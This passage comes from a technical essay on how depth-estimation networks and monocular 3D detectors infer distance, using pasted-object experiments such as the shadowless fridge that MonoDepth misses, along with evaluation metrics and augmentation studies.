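When van Dijk and de Croon examined the KITTI images, they found a shadow under nearly every car. Ibarra-Arenado, Tjahjadi and colleagues (2017), in *Shadow-Based Vehicle Detection in Urban Traffic*, explain why this cue is so dependable. A car's underside is close to the road. It blocks direct sunlight and much of the light from the sky, so only a little light enters from the sides. The road beneath the car is therefore darker than the road around it in sunshine, under cloud and even in shade. The cue depends on daylight,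 and KITTI was recorded only in daytime.

Engineers had been building vehicle detectors that rely on this shadow for years. One common method, which Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues review, first measures the grey levels of the free road ahead. It then marks any region darker than m − 3σ as a possible shadow, and so as a possible vehicle, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those grey levels. Their own program searches upwards from the bottom of the image for changes from lighter road to something darker. A white edge would not pass this test, just as it did not lead MonoDepth to detect an obstacle.

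The engineers also knew that the m − 3σ rule makes everything darker than the road a candidate, including shadows that fall to the side of a vehicle. So they used shadows as a first stage, and a slower program then checked whether each candidate was a vehicle. MonoDepth has no separate second stage, so a dark shape on the road can go straight into the depth map as an obstacle, as the black triangle did.

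MonoDepth learned to use shadows during training, which gave little advantage to any other method. A network might learn that an obstacle is anything that rises from the road, or that it is whatever stands above a thick dark strip. For a car with a shadow, both rules lead to the same disparities, the same reconstruction of the other camera's view, and the same training error. Only an obstacle without a dark strip could favour the first rule. If ten of the 29,000 training images contained such an obstacle, and it covered 1% of each, these obstacles would make up about three of every million training pixels. Getting them wrong would barely raise the training error.

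The second rule is also easier to apply, because it needs only a local pattern of light and dark exactly where the object meets the road. The network can use this one feature both to detect an obstacle and to find the image row from which it can estimate the obstacle's distance. To recognise that an arbitrary surface rises from the ground, it would need to use much more of the image.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the same pattern in many other tasks. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted cows well enough during training. The reverse error also occurs, when a network labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. MonoDepth's two kinds of error match these closely. It misses the fridge, which lacks the usual sign of an obstacle, and mistakes the black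 triangle for an obstacle because it has that sign.

This explanation is convincing because the dataset matches the behaviour, but it remains an inference. Van Dijk and de Croon state that their work does not show where the behaviour comes from. A direct test would be to retrain the same network on KITTI images with the shadows under cars removed, then test it on an image with the same fridge pasted in.

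### Why average scores do not reveal the problem

MonoDepth scored well for its time, and its scores did not reveal this weakness, partly because the test images resemble the training images too closely. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. KITTI's test images come from the same car, region and few days as its training images, so the obstacles in them have the same shadows, and a network that detects shadows can score as well as one that detects obstacles.

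Adding a few unusual objects to the test set would not help much, because they would be small. As with the fridge earlier, an error of 100% on an object that covers 1% of the measured pixels adds only 0.01 to the image's Abs Rel. If every test image contained such an object and MonoDepth missed them all, its score would rise from 0.124 to about 0.134. If only one of the 200 images contained one, the score would rise by 0.00005, too little to show at three decimal places. Godard and colleagues lowered the error from 0.124 to 0.104 by first training the network on Cityscapes. A network with this extra training could miss an obstacle in every image and still rank above a network without it that missed none.

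*Neural Camera Models* (2022) makes the same point with a tyre lying on a road beside a large tree. A network that estimates the depth of the road very accurately but misses the tyre can score better than one that finds the tyre but is less precise on the tree, because the tree covers many more pixels than the tyre.

The tyre illustrates a further difficulty, which remains even if the average covers only the pixels of the obstacle. From the formula for a missed object, the relative error at height h is

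e = h/(Y − h)

If a network misses a tyre lying flat on the road, and predicts the depth of the road behind it instead, the predicted depth is too large. For a tyre 20 cm high, seen from KITTI's camera height of 1.65 m, the error is 14% at the top of the tyre and less everywhere below. MonoDepth's average error over whole images is 12.4%, so a network could miss the tyre completely and its error there would still look ordinary.

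Measurements on newer networks show the same effect. *CARD* (Elazab, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of German and Italian roads with boxes drawn around speed bumps and potholes. Elazab and colleagues scaled each predicted depth map to the correct median before measuring the error. By Abs Rel, Depth Anything V2 did better inside the boxes (0.055) than over the whole image (0.096). But when they converted its depth predictions into height above the road, only 62% of the pixels in the boxes were within 10 cm of the true height, and many speed bumps are no higher than that. FoundationStereo, which uses two cameras, reached 98.6%.

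The same problem affects training. Elazab and colleagues found that further training with an ordinary depth error barely improved MoGe-2 on these irregularities, because the network mainly fitted the overall structure of the scene. After they added a term for errors in height, the share of pixels within 10 cm rose from 89.3% to 98.1%. Small obstacles can evidently affect what a network learns if the training error gives them enough weight.

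Some researchers have tried to correct the scores by weighting objects by importance. In *Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Bader, Eisemann and colleagues (2024) tested nine networks on 1,080 images of outdoor and off-road scenes. In one example, Metric3D V2 had a lower mean absolute error than Depth Anything V2 (3.77 against 6.00), but it failed to separate a pole and a car's mirror from the camper van behind them. Depth Anything V2 showed both clearly. Bader and colleagues' score gives more weight to nearby objects and to classes that often appear in accident records, and it put Depth Anything V2 slightly ahead in this scene.

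This weighting would do little for a fridge, though. Bader and colleagues took the weights from 22,385 accidents in Germany, where the other party was a car in 50% and a pedestrian in 8%. A fridge would most naturally belong to "other object", which made up 0.75%. The statistics describe what was hit by human drivers, who do not have MonoDepth's difficulty with fridges. The score also needs a class label for every object and can account for unlabelled ones only through a plain average over the whole image.

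Averages can hide errors even when nothing in the scene is unusual. In *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) distorted the correct depth maps of 95 computer-generated scenes in several ways, then compared scores on common error measures with human judgments. The scores on all the widely used measures changed very little when a smooth surface became bumpy, although people noticed the bumps easily. Wu and colleagues doubt that any single measure suits every purpose.

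Abs Rel is still useful. In *On the Metrics for Evaluating Monocular Depth Estimation*, Gurram and López (2023) trained 3D object detectors on the output of different depth networks and found that Abs Rel predicted fairly well which networks would give the best detection results. But these detectors look only for the classes they were trained on, so a network's good ranking on familiar objects is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. The share of obstacles that appear in the depth map at all is a better measure for unfamiliar objects, because it counts each missed fridge as one complete failure, however few pixels the fridge covers.

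### What a cut-out without a shadow can prove

One objection to the fridge test is that it may have revealed a flaw in the image rather than in the network. Real objects in daylight usually darken the ground beside or beneath them, so a fridge pasted in without a shadow shows something that hardly ever occurs. It could be a picture painted on the road, and the network would then be right to predict flat road.

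The comparison with the pasted car does not settle this, because the car's cut-out seems to have included the shadow beneath it. The car therefore differed from the fridge in two respects, being both familiar and dark at the bottom. The experiments with missing car parts and added shadows help to separate them:

| Pasted object | With a dark base | Without a dark base |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Detected | Only the two sides detected |
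| Dog | Detected | Missed |
| Fridge | Detected up to the line between its doors | Missed |

Removing the dark base from a familiar object largely removed the object from the depth map, and adding one to an unfamiliar object made it appear. The fridge was equally new to the network with or without a shadow, and its cut edges and lighting were the same, so these factors can't explain the failure unless the missing shadow also played a part. Of the three hypotheses set out earlier, hypothesis C predicts this result if the network applies ground-plane geometry only where it finds a learned feature, and that feature is a dark region at the base. Under hypothesis B, the network applies the geometry to anything that stands on the road, so the fridge should have appeared even without a shadow.

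The objection is therefore right about the cause, but the failure is still a fault in the network. A person can see the fridge in the pasted image, even though the editing is bad. More importantly, not every real obstacle has the thick dark strip that MonoDepth seems to need. As Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues explain, the strip under a car comes from the narrow gap between its underside and the road. A fridge or a cardboard box standing flat on the asphalt has no such gap. In sunshine its shadow falls to one side and may point away from the camera, and under an overcast sky the shadow may be faint. At night the cue is unreliable even for cars, and detectors designed for night driving use tail lights instead.

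Still, this evidence is limited. Van Dijk and de Croon show the fridge and the dog as examples and give no detection rate. They write that MonoDepth does not detect such objects reliably, which is weaker than saying it never detects them. The experiment with 60 backgrounds is more systematic, but it used a different pasted shape, and all the backgrounds came from KITTI. The painted shadows also do not show how the network would react to real ones, which are seldom completely black and often have soft edges. To find out how often MonoDepth would miss a real fridge, someone would have to photograph many objects on real roads in different weather and measure their distances.

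In the table's first row, removing the bottom edge of a car removes part of its outline as well as its shadow, so the missing darkness may not be the only reason the network fails to detect the car. This is less of a concern because a thick white edge completes the outline and the network still does not detect the object.

Van Dijk and de Croon tested four networks with the resized and repositioned cars but only MonoDepth with the obstacles, so the obstacle results show what one network learned from one dataset. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* reproduced the findings for MonoDepth and also concluded that it relies heavily on a dark border at the ground. In the same tests, the newer network DPT detected the fridge without any shadow.

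## The same test on a network trained on many datasets

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a 2023 paper by Peter Mortimer and Hans-Joachim Wünsche, repeats van Dijk and de Croon's experiments to compare MonoDepth with DPT-Hybrid, a newer network trained on a mix of datasets. DPT-Hybrid detected the fridge even when it had no shadow, so not all depth networks share MonoDepth's failure. The paper does not establish why DPT-Hybrid succeeded.

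*Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun, 2021) introduced DPT as an alternative to purely convolutional networks. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring results, so information from distant parts of the image comes together only after many layers. A transformer divides the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token can take in information from every other token, however far apart their patches are. DPT-Hybrid combines the two designs. A ResNet-50 convolutional network computes the tokens, twelve transformer layers process them, and a convolutional decoder turns them into a depth map.

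### What DPT did differently

DPT also detected thin vertical parts of a cut-up car better than MonoDepth did, but like MonoDepth, it had difficulty with thin horizontal parts, such as the top of a car on its own. The weakness of side-by-side stereo cameras can explain DPT's difficulty only if much of the depth data in its training mix also came from stereo matching.

In the cropping test for camera pitch, DPT's predicted horizon followed the shift more closely than MonoDepth's. Mortimer and Wünsche suggest that DPT's more varied training images could be the reason.

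The results on apparent size are harder to interpret. Mortimer and Wünsche conclude from the original tests with pasted cars that DPT still depends on the ground contact point, though less than MonoDepth does, and that a known object's size helps DPT estimate depth accurately. But the slides for *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* state that apparent size is not a depth cue for either network. These statements can both be true if a car's size helps DPT when it agrees with the car's position but has little effect when only the size changes. MonoDepth behaved somewhat similarly, since its estimates scattered more when size and position disagreed.

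The tests with unusual objects use only a few images and give no detection rate. If a network detects one object out of one, its true detection rate could be as low as 5% at the 95% confidence level. Ten detections in ten independent trials would raise that lower limit to 74%, and fifty in fifty would raise it to 94%. The fridge test shows a real difference between the networks because both received the same image, but it doesn't show how reliably DPT detects novel objects.

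### Architecture or training data

DPT-Hybrid differs from MonoDepth in its training as well as its architecture. Its first training set, MIX 6, contained about 1.4 million images, some 48 times as many as MonoDepth's 29,000. The KITTI images were used only in a second, shorter stage, called fine-tuning. MonoDepth learned by reconstructing one stereo view from the other, while DPT learned from depth maps supplied with the images. Mortimer and Wünsche mention the larger training set as a caveat.

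DPT was fine-tuned on KITTI, whose images show the same German streets with a dark strip under nearly every car, yet it detected an obstacle that had no such strip. Training on KITTI therefore does not always make a network depend on the shadow. DPT's earlier training, its architecture, or both must have prevented that dependence.

Separating these explanations would require training one architecture twice, once on KITTI alone and once on the mix, with the same kind of depth labels. Both versions would then be tested on the same objects pasted into the same scenes. If only the version trained on the mix detected the fridge, the data would be responsible. If both detected it, the architecture or the training signal would be enough to detect it without the mix. A third version, trained on a random 29,000 images from the mix, would show whether the variety of the images matters or only their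 number.

Suitable networks already exist for part of this comparison. Ranftl and colleagues retrained MiDaS, a fully convolutional network, on MIX 6. Birkl, Wofk and Müller (2023), in *MiDaS v3.1*, offer versions of MiDaS with several different transformer encoders, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. Bae, Hwang and Im (2023), in *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures*, trained transformer-based depth networks on KITTI alone. Nobody seems to have published the fridge test for any of them, so only two of the four combinations have a result:

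| Architecture | KITTI only | Large mix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MonoDepth: missed the fridge without a shadow | MiDaS on MIX 6: no known test |
| With transformer layers | Networks of Bae and colleagues: no known test | DPT-Hybrid, fine-tuned on KITTI: detected it |

Ordinary accuracy scores suggest that more training data and a newer architecture both help. Ranftl and colleagues tested networks on KITTI without training them on it, and counted the pixels whose depth was wrong by more than a factor of 1.25. The original MiDaS, trained on a smaller mix, got 23.9% of pixels wrong. Retraining it on MIX 6 cut this by 7.8 percentage points to 16.1%, and the newer DPT-Hybrid, trained on the same data, cut it by another 4.5 points to 11.6%. The architecture mattered more than the data on ETH3D, another test set, where Abs Rel fell from 0.129 to 0.116 with the larger mix and then to 0.093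 with DPT-Hybrid. None of these scores measures how well a network handles a small obstacle, for the same reasons that MonoDepth's score was uninformative.

Bae and colleagues kept the training data fixed and varied the encoder. With five different encoders, their network had an Abs Rel between 0.111 and 0.125 on KITTI, so the encoders performed similarly on ordinary test images. They then altered the test images to look like watercolours or pencil sketches, or to carry textures from other pictures. Most of the transformer-based networks coped much better with these changes than the convolutional ones, and they also did better on datasets unlike KITTI. One exception was ConvNeXt, a convolutional encoder that borrows design features from transformers and behaved much like one. The other was RegionViT, a transformer that concentrates on local regions and was as sensitive to texture as a convolutional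 network. Bae and colleagues conclude that these differences depend on how locally an encoder combines information. This matters for the fridge because a dark strip is a local pattern, whereas a surface rising from the road is easier to recognise from a larger part of the scene.

*Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2023) includes the opposite comparison, of one architecture trained on two datasets. The test used 23,800 rendered images of black cylinders on a white background, so that relative size was the only depth cue. DenseDepth, a convolutional network, did well after training on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, but was among the worst after training on KITTI. Van Dijk and de Croon had suggested KITTI's fixed camera and the nature of convolution as possible reasons why their four networks ignored size. DenseDepth is also convolutional,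 and it did well when trained on NYUv2, so convolution alone does not prevent a network from responding to size.

However, the cylinder test is a weak measure of size perception. A black cylinder in an empty white space looks like nothing in KITTI, so the network trained on KITTI might have failed for many reasons. Arampatzakis and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to each prediction before scoring it. Those two numbers can match the distances of two cylinders exactly if the network predicts a different uniform depth for each. If the fit allows negative scales, this is true even when the network puts the wrong cylinder in front.

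The training data seem more likely than the transformer architecture to be the main reason DPT detected the fridge. A transformer trained on KITTI alone would still learn from obstacles that nearly all have dark bases, and learning a more general rule would do little to reduce its training error. But the question remains open, because the encoders that Bae and colleagues trained on identical images learned different things.

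### Six depth cues in large vision models

More recent work examines a network's internal features instead of its depth maps. In *DepthCues* (2024), Danier, Aygün and colleagues tested whether the features of 20 large vision models contain information about each of six cues that people use to perceive depth. Only some of these models produce depth maps, while others learned to classify images, match them to captions or fill in missing parts.

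The method is called probing. Danier and colleagues froze each model, so that its features could not change, and trained a small network, the probe, to solve a task from those features. If the probe succeeds on new images, the features contain the necessary information. For tasks that compare two regions A and B, the probe's input was

f = (mean of the features in A) − (mean of the features in B)

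The other tasks required the features of one object or of the whole image. Danier and colleagues tried up to four layers of each model, kept the one that worked best on validation images, and repeated the training five times.

Each task stands in for one cue. For elevation, the probe has to find the horizon line in photographs that Danier and colleagues rotated by up to 30 degrees. For size, it has to decide which of two objects is larger in three dimensions, using scenes from KITTI and an indoor dataset. The remaining tasks are to match shadows to objects, tell whether something partly hides an object, find the point where parallel lines converge, and judge from texture alone which part of a surface is closer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Horizon lines and convergence points count as correct if they are close enough to the true ones.

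| Cue | Depth Anything V2 | DINOv2 | MiDaS (transformer version) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 83.7 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 27.6 |
| Light and shadow | 84.7 | 84.0 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Occlusion | 81.0 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 58.4 |
| Perspective | 96.9 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 58.4 |
| Size | 83.5 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 68.4 |
| Texture gradient | 90.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

Guessing would score about 50% on every task except elevation and perspective. Danier and colleagues scored about 95% when they did a sample of all six tasks themselves. Depth Anything V2 had the highest average, but DINOv2, which learned without any depth labels, came second and beat MiDaS on five of the six cues. CLIP, which learned to match images to captions, came last.

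Architecture and data again both seem to matter. When trained to classify images from the same large collection, a standard vision transformer scored higher than ConvNeXt on elevation (71.7% against 62.5%), shadows (74.4% against 61.9%) and perspective (87.6% against 55.1%), but slightly lower on size. Among models that learned without captions, the average score rose with the number of training images (correlation 0.69). Danier and colleagues warn that they could not control for every other difference between the models.

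### Why encoding a cue is not the same as using it

A successful probe shows that a model's features contain information about a cue, but the part of the network that produces the depth map may ignore it. The size task, for example, does not require the probe to estimate distance. A network could encode that vans are larger than cars and still compute a van's distance entirely from where it touches the ground.

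A probe's score can also depend partly on the probe's own computation. On the shadow task, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted features, performed close to chance with both Depth Anything V2 and DINOv2. Only a probe with an extra layer reached the scores in the table, so the features contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could use.

Depth Anything V2 may encode the horizon's position without making full use of it to estimate depth. A probe could usually find the horizon from the network's features, even though many of the photographs were tilted. Yet the network's depth maps became less accurate when Tang and colleagues rotated the images. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different images and the probe was trained on rotated ones.

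Changing the features directly is a better test of whether a model uses the depth information in them. Zou and Marttinen did this with vision-language models, after finding that the features held correct depth information for many questions the models answered wrong. They found the direction in the features that separated closer objects from farther ones, then moved the two objects' features further apart along it, keeping the order the model already encoded. Without any change to the model's weights, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% when vertical position was misleading, and from 50.2% to 90.8% when size was misleading. Gemma-4-12B improved only from 34.0% to 37.6% when position was misleading. So depth information that can be read from the features can influence an answer, but how much depends on the model.

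Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on their six tasks. When they combined the new features with the original ones, a linear probe's accuracy on NYUv2 depth rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. Adding random numbers instead of the new features did not help. This small gain shows that information about the cues can improve depth estimates, but it does not show that existing depth networks rely on that information.

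### The missing test of newer networks

No one seems to have published a pasted-object or cue-conflict test of Depth Anything V2 or 3, Depth Pro, UniDepthV2 or MoGe-2 that follows van Dijk and de Croon's design. Researchers have tested some newer networks on altered objects in rendered scenes and on unknown obstacles on real roads, but those tests do not make a car's size and position indicate different distances.

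The closest published experiment concerns the first Depth Anything. Lau, Dasmahapatra and Kim, in *Feature Contribution in Monocular Depth Estimation*, divided images into objects and scrambled one property of each object at a time, while leaving its outline and position unchanged. Abs Rel changed as follows:

| Scrambled property | KITTI | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| Hue | 0.083 | 0.054 |
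| Saturation | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| Brightness | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Texture | 0.147 | 0.110 |

As with MonoDepth, Depth Anything's predictions suffered much more from lost texture than from false colours, which did little harm. In one street scene, it gave a whole stretch of road a single depth once the texture was gone. Lau and colleagues also observed that sudden changes in brightness often led to sudden changes in predicted depth. Their average errors don't show whether a dark patch on the road would appear as an obstacle, as MonoDepth's black triangle did, but this observation makes that worth testing.

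Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues, in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, blacked out parts of 110 underwater photographs and measured how the output of Depth Anything V1 and V2 changed. Relative to the area covered, hiding a region had the greatest effect on the predicted depth of that region itself. But much of the most influential image content lay outside that region, so both networks also use the surrounding scene. Fischer and colleagues caution that findings from older convolutional networks may not apply to these models.

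At least one of MonoDepth's biases seems to persist in current models. *SpatialArena* (2026), which compares ten models, including UniDepthV2 and Depth Pro, reports that current models still rely on the ground being at the bottom of the image and the sky at the top, and have not learned to predict depth independently of rotation. This is a prior about the scene, so it does not show how the models would handle an unfamiliar object in an upright image.

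Recent cue-conflict experiments have mostly used vision-language models rather than depth networks. Min and colleagues extended their work on vertical position to size, and found that models relying on size did worse as the farther object grew larger than the nearer one. *CueClash* (2026) reports that models seem to place objects by the centre of their image region and give almost no weight to where the objects touch the ground. MonoDepth did nearly the opposite in the pasted-car tests, so results from vision-language models are a poor substitute for testing depth networks.

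Researchers already use depth networks to judge pasted objects. *PhysInsert* (2026), which presents a method for adding objects to photographs, runs Depth Anything 3 on the edited image and the target image and compares the two depth maps where the object stands. A good score means the maps agree, which is useful only if the network detects the object. If it missed the object in both images, both maps would show the background and the score would still be excellent.

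## Cars pasted in front of 3D object detectors

In *Geometry-aware data augmentation for monocular 3D object detection*, Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021) pasted cars into KITTI images to test monocular 3D detectors, which predict a class, a 3D box and a distance for each object instead of a depth map. The distance estimates followed the cars' apparent size, the cue that the four depth-map networks had not used.

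### How the two detectors work

One of the detectors, M3D-RPN (Brazil and Liu, 2019), uses anchors, which are template boxes of fixed pixel size that the network compares with the image at every position. Each anchor also has a typical distance, real size and viewing angle, averaged over the training objects that overlap it well, and the network predicts only corrections to these averages. Larger anchors start from shorter distances, so apparent size is linked to distance before training begins. The design also accounts for vertical position by giving some layers different weights for different bands of rows, because a fixed camera tends to show nearer things lower in the image.

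The other detector was a modified version of CenterNet, an anchor-free detector introduced in *Objects as Points* (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, 2019). CenterNet produces a heatmap for each object class and treats every peak as the centre of an object. It uses the image features at that point to predict the object's distance, dimensions in metres and orientation. It therefore has to learn any relation between size and distance from its training images.

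### Moving a car to a new distance

KITTI's detection labels give boxes, not outlines, so Lian and colleagues cut out the objects with a separate segmentation network. They discarded objects that were cut off by the image border or hard to see, and those that did not seem to stand on flat ground. They then pasted each cut-out as follows:

1. Sample a new distance Z′ at random.
2. Keep the car's orientation and move it along its line of sight, so that its sideways offset X becomes X′ = X · Z′/Z.
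3. Use the position formula, Z = fY/(y − y_h), to find where the car must stand in order to touch the road at that distance.
4. Keep the car's real dimensions and project the corners of its 3D box into the image, which gives the new outline box for the cut-out.
5. Check the result against the size formula, Z = fH/h, and reject it if the two disagree.

The second step is necessary because a photograph of a car cannot be turned to show another side. Moving the car along its line of sight keeps it in the same image column and at the same viewing angle. For example, a car 10 m away and 2 m to the left would end up 30 m away and 6 m to the left.

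### Size matters more than position

Lian and colleagues also changed one cue at a time, as van Dijk and de Croon had done. The estimated distance changed when they altered only a car's size, but not when they altered only its position. They conclude that detectors use apparent size rather than vertical position.

This is probably too strong, because vertical position does affect detectors in other tests. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on simulated street scenes from one camera height and tested them from others. Raising the camera leaves a car's distance unchanged but moves the car down in the image. With the camera 0.76 m higher, the detector GUP Net placed cars 0.63 m too near on average, and with the camera 0.70 m lower, it placed them 0.53 m too far away.

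These errors are small compared with what position alone would cause. With the KITTI-like camera height of 1.65 m, raising the camera by 0.76 m moves the wheels of a car 20 m away down by 27 pixels. A network that used only the position formula, with the old camera height, would place the car at

20 × 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.76) ≈ 13.7 m

which is 6.3 m too near, or ten times GUP Net's average error. The comparison is rough, since the simulated cars stood at many distances, but it suggests that position has a real influence and a much weaker one than size.

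Another test by Lian and colleagues also suggests that the detectors use position. Earlier research had suggested that networks work out position partly from the edges of the image, so they blacked out the borders of the images. This left the size and position of the remaining cars unchanged, but average precision, the usual score for detectors, still fell from 54.3 to 40.2 for M3D-RPN and from 49.9 to 38.8 for CenterNet. The loss of the cars' surroundings may also have contributed to the fall.

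### Distance is the main source of error

Average precision combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, and 100 is a perfect score. In these tests, a box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the true box was at least half of the volume that the two covered together. Suppose that a predicted box is perfect except that it is displaced by δ along the car's length L. The overlap is then

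(L − δ)/(L + δ)

which stays above one half as long as δ is less than L/3. For a car 4 m long this allows an error of 1.3 m, only 4% of the distance if the car is 30 m away. An error of that size would hardly matter in Abs Rel.

With cars pasted at consistent sizes and positions, M3D-RPN's average precision fell from 54.3 to 35.2 and CenterNet's from 49.9 to 36.2. To find out which part of the prediction caused the drop, Lian and colleagues kept the detector's estimate of one component and replaced all the others with their true values. "Image position" in the table is where the centre of the 3D box appears in the image.

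| Estimated by the detector | M3D-RPN, original images | M3D-RPN, pasted cars | CenterNet, original images | CenterNet, pasted cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.3 | 35.2 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Only distance | 55.6 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 42.3 |
| Only dimensions | 99.1 | 83.4 | 98.9 | 82.0 |
| Only image position | 98.9 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 97.0 |

On the original images, distance was almost the only thing the detectors got seriously wrong. Correcting everything except distance raised the scores by about one point, while correcting distance and all but one of the other components brought them close to 100. With pasted cars, distance remained the largest source of error, but the detectors now also misjudged the cars' dimensions.

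Lian and colleagues do not explain the errors in dimensions. One possible cause is that resizing a photograph does not reproduce the perspective of a more distant car. Halving the size of an image has the same effect as doubling the distance of every point in it. If the near end of a 4 m car is 8 m away and its far end is 12 m away, halving the image moves them to 16 m and 24 m, so the pasted car has the perspective of a car 8 m long. A detector that overestimates a car's real size may also place it too far away, which would add to the errors in distance.

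Poor editing probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. When Lian and colleagues enlarged or shrank entire images, which creates no cut edges or missing shadows, the scores fell even further, to 31.3 for M3D-RPN and 23.3 for CenterNet.

### Why the task may decide the cue

Van Dijk and de Croon proposed that their networks ignore size because KITTI has a single camera height and because the networks use convolution. These two reasons cannot be sufficient, since the 3D detectors share both features and still respond to size. Training on laser measurements does not explain the difference either, because Semodepth learned partly from laser depth and its estimates still followed position.

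The difference in task is a more likely reason, although this is an inference that Lian and colleagues did not test. A detector learns from labelled objects of a few classes, and the labels include each object's real dimensions. It therefore has to learn how large cars are, and cars vary so little in size that their apparent size gives a good estimate of distance. A depth-map network has no such labels, and its training error covers the whole scene. Much of a street image is road, which has no typical size, but its distance depends almost entirely on the image row. Once the network has learned this rule, it can estimate an obstacle's distance from that of the road where the obstacle touches the ground.

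How training measures errors may reinforce the difference. In the earlier examples with an object 30 m away, a slight camera pitch shifted the position formula's estimate by 3 to 4 m, while a typical error in height shifted the size formula's estimate by only 1.7 m. Size is therefore the better guide for distant cars. CenterNet's training measures errors in metres, so errors on these cars count heavily. MonoDepth learned from disparities, where an error of one metre amounts to about 4 pixels at 10 m but only 0.4 pixels at 30 m, so accuracy at long range did less to reduce its training error.

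The designs of other detectors fit this explanation. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Bottom-Up for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, observe that most image-based detectors infer location mainly from apparent size and neglect position. When Kumar and colleagues made a detector use only the position formula, its average precision at the normal camera height was 26.6, compared with 53.8 for GUP Net. (They required an overlap of 0.7, which is stricter than one half.)

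*Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many recent detectors use the size formula explicitly, and identifies a flaw in how they apply it. The height of a car's outline in the image depends on the car's nearest part, so the formula gives the distance to that part rather than to the car's centre. For a 4 m car seen from directly behind, the calculated distance is 2 m too short even with perfect measurements.

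If engineers build the size cue into a detector, that design choice explains the detector's reliance on size at least as well as the task does. This objection applies to M3D-RPN, whose anchors link size to distance from the start, but not to CenterNet, which has no anchors. A cleaner comparison would train one network to output both a depth map and a list of boxes, then paste the same cars into its test images. If the task determines which cue a network uses, shrinking a car should change the predicted distance of its box more than its distance in the depth map.

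### An object with no label

Lian and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of object, but the detectors' designs suggest that either would most likely output no box for a fridge, with or without a shadow under it. CenterNet has a heatmap for each class it was trained to detect, and none for fridges. M3D-RPN's training assigns every candidate box that matches no labelled object to a background class, so an unlabelled fridge in the training images would train it to treat fridges as background.

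A detector might also mistake a novel object for a familiar one, and relying on size would then give the wrong distance. A dog 0.6 m tall at 10 m has the same height in the image as a 1.75 m pedestrian at 29 m. If the detector classified the dog as a pedestrian and used its apparent size to estimate distance, it would place the dog almost three times too far away. Hypothesis A, under which a network applies a typical size to each familiar class, predicts both kinds of failure. It fits these detectors fairly well, although it did not fit the depth-map networks.

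Open-vocabulary detectors, such as *3D-MOOD*, accept the names of the objects to look for as text, so they are not limited to a fixed list. They cannot rely on knowing an object's typical size, and several take their distances from depth foundation models. Those models are not yet accurate enough for this. *RefineAny3D* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a strong detector's distances with those of a depth foundation model, and average precision fell by 3.68 points, whereas using the true distances raised it by 29.92 points.

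In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) argue that the main weakness of open-vocabulary detectors is naming objects, not locating them. In one example, five detectors located the same vehicle well but disagreed about what it was. Their measurements show that location is a problem too. They counted an object as found, whatever its label, if a predicted box overlapped it by at least 0.15, which allows the box for a 4 m car to be almost 3 m out of place. The best detector on KITTI found 73% of objects, but the best on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, found only 33%.

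### Training on pasted cars

Lian and colleagues also used their pasting procedure to create training images, adding two objects to each. They trained CenterNet on these images and scored it at KITTI's stricter overlap threshold of 0.7. Average precision rose from 13.8 to 17.3. When the pasted objects kept their original 3D labels, which no longer matched their size and position, average precision fell to 13.2. The improvement evidently depended on labels that agreed with the geometry.

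Adding random colour changes and three changes to whole images (rescaling, cropping and simulated camera movement) raised CenterNet's score to 21.7. M3D-RPN improved less, from 14.5 to 16.9. Lian and colleagues suspected that its anchors already supplied some of the geometry, so they built a version that predicted distances and dimensions directly. This version started lower, at 11.6, but supported their explanation by gaining 3.7 points from the geometric changes, twice as much as the version with anchors.

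The training also made distance estimates less erratic when cars changed size and position together. The revised paper, *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022), includes a second table of scores on altered images, apparently for the retrained detectors. There, pasted cars lower M3D-RPN's score from 65.9 to 53.2, a drop of 12.7 points, compared with 19.1 before. CenterNet loses 5 points on rescaled images, down from more than 26.

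Later methods make the pasted objects more realistic. *3D Copy-Paste* (2023) inserts virtual objects into indoor photographs, estimates the lighting at each spot and adds matching shadows. This also improved detection, but the added shadows would not teach a network to detect an obstacle without a shadow.

Consistent pasting is also unlikely to change which cue a detector relies on. A pasted car's size always indicates the same distance as its position, so a detector that uses only size can fit the new training images as well as one that uses both.

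## Two ways to change how a network uses vertical image position

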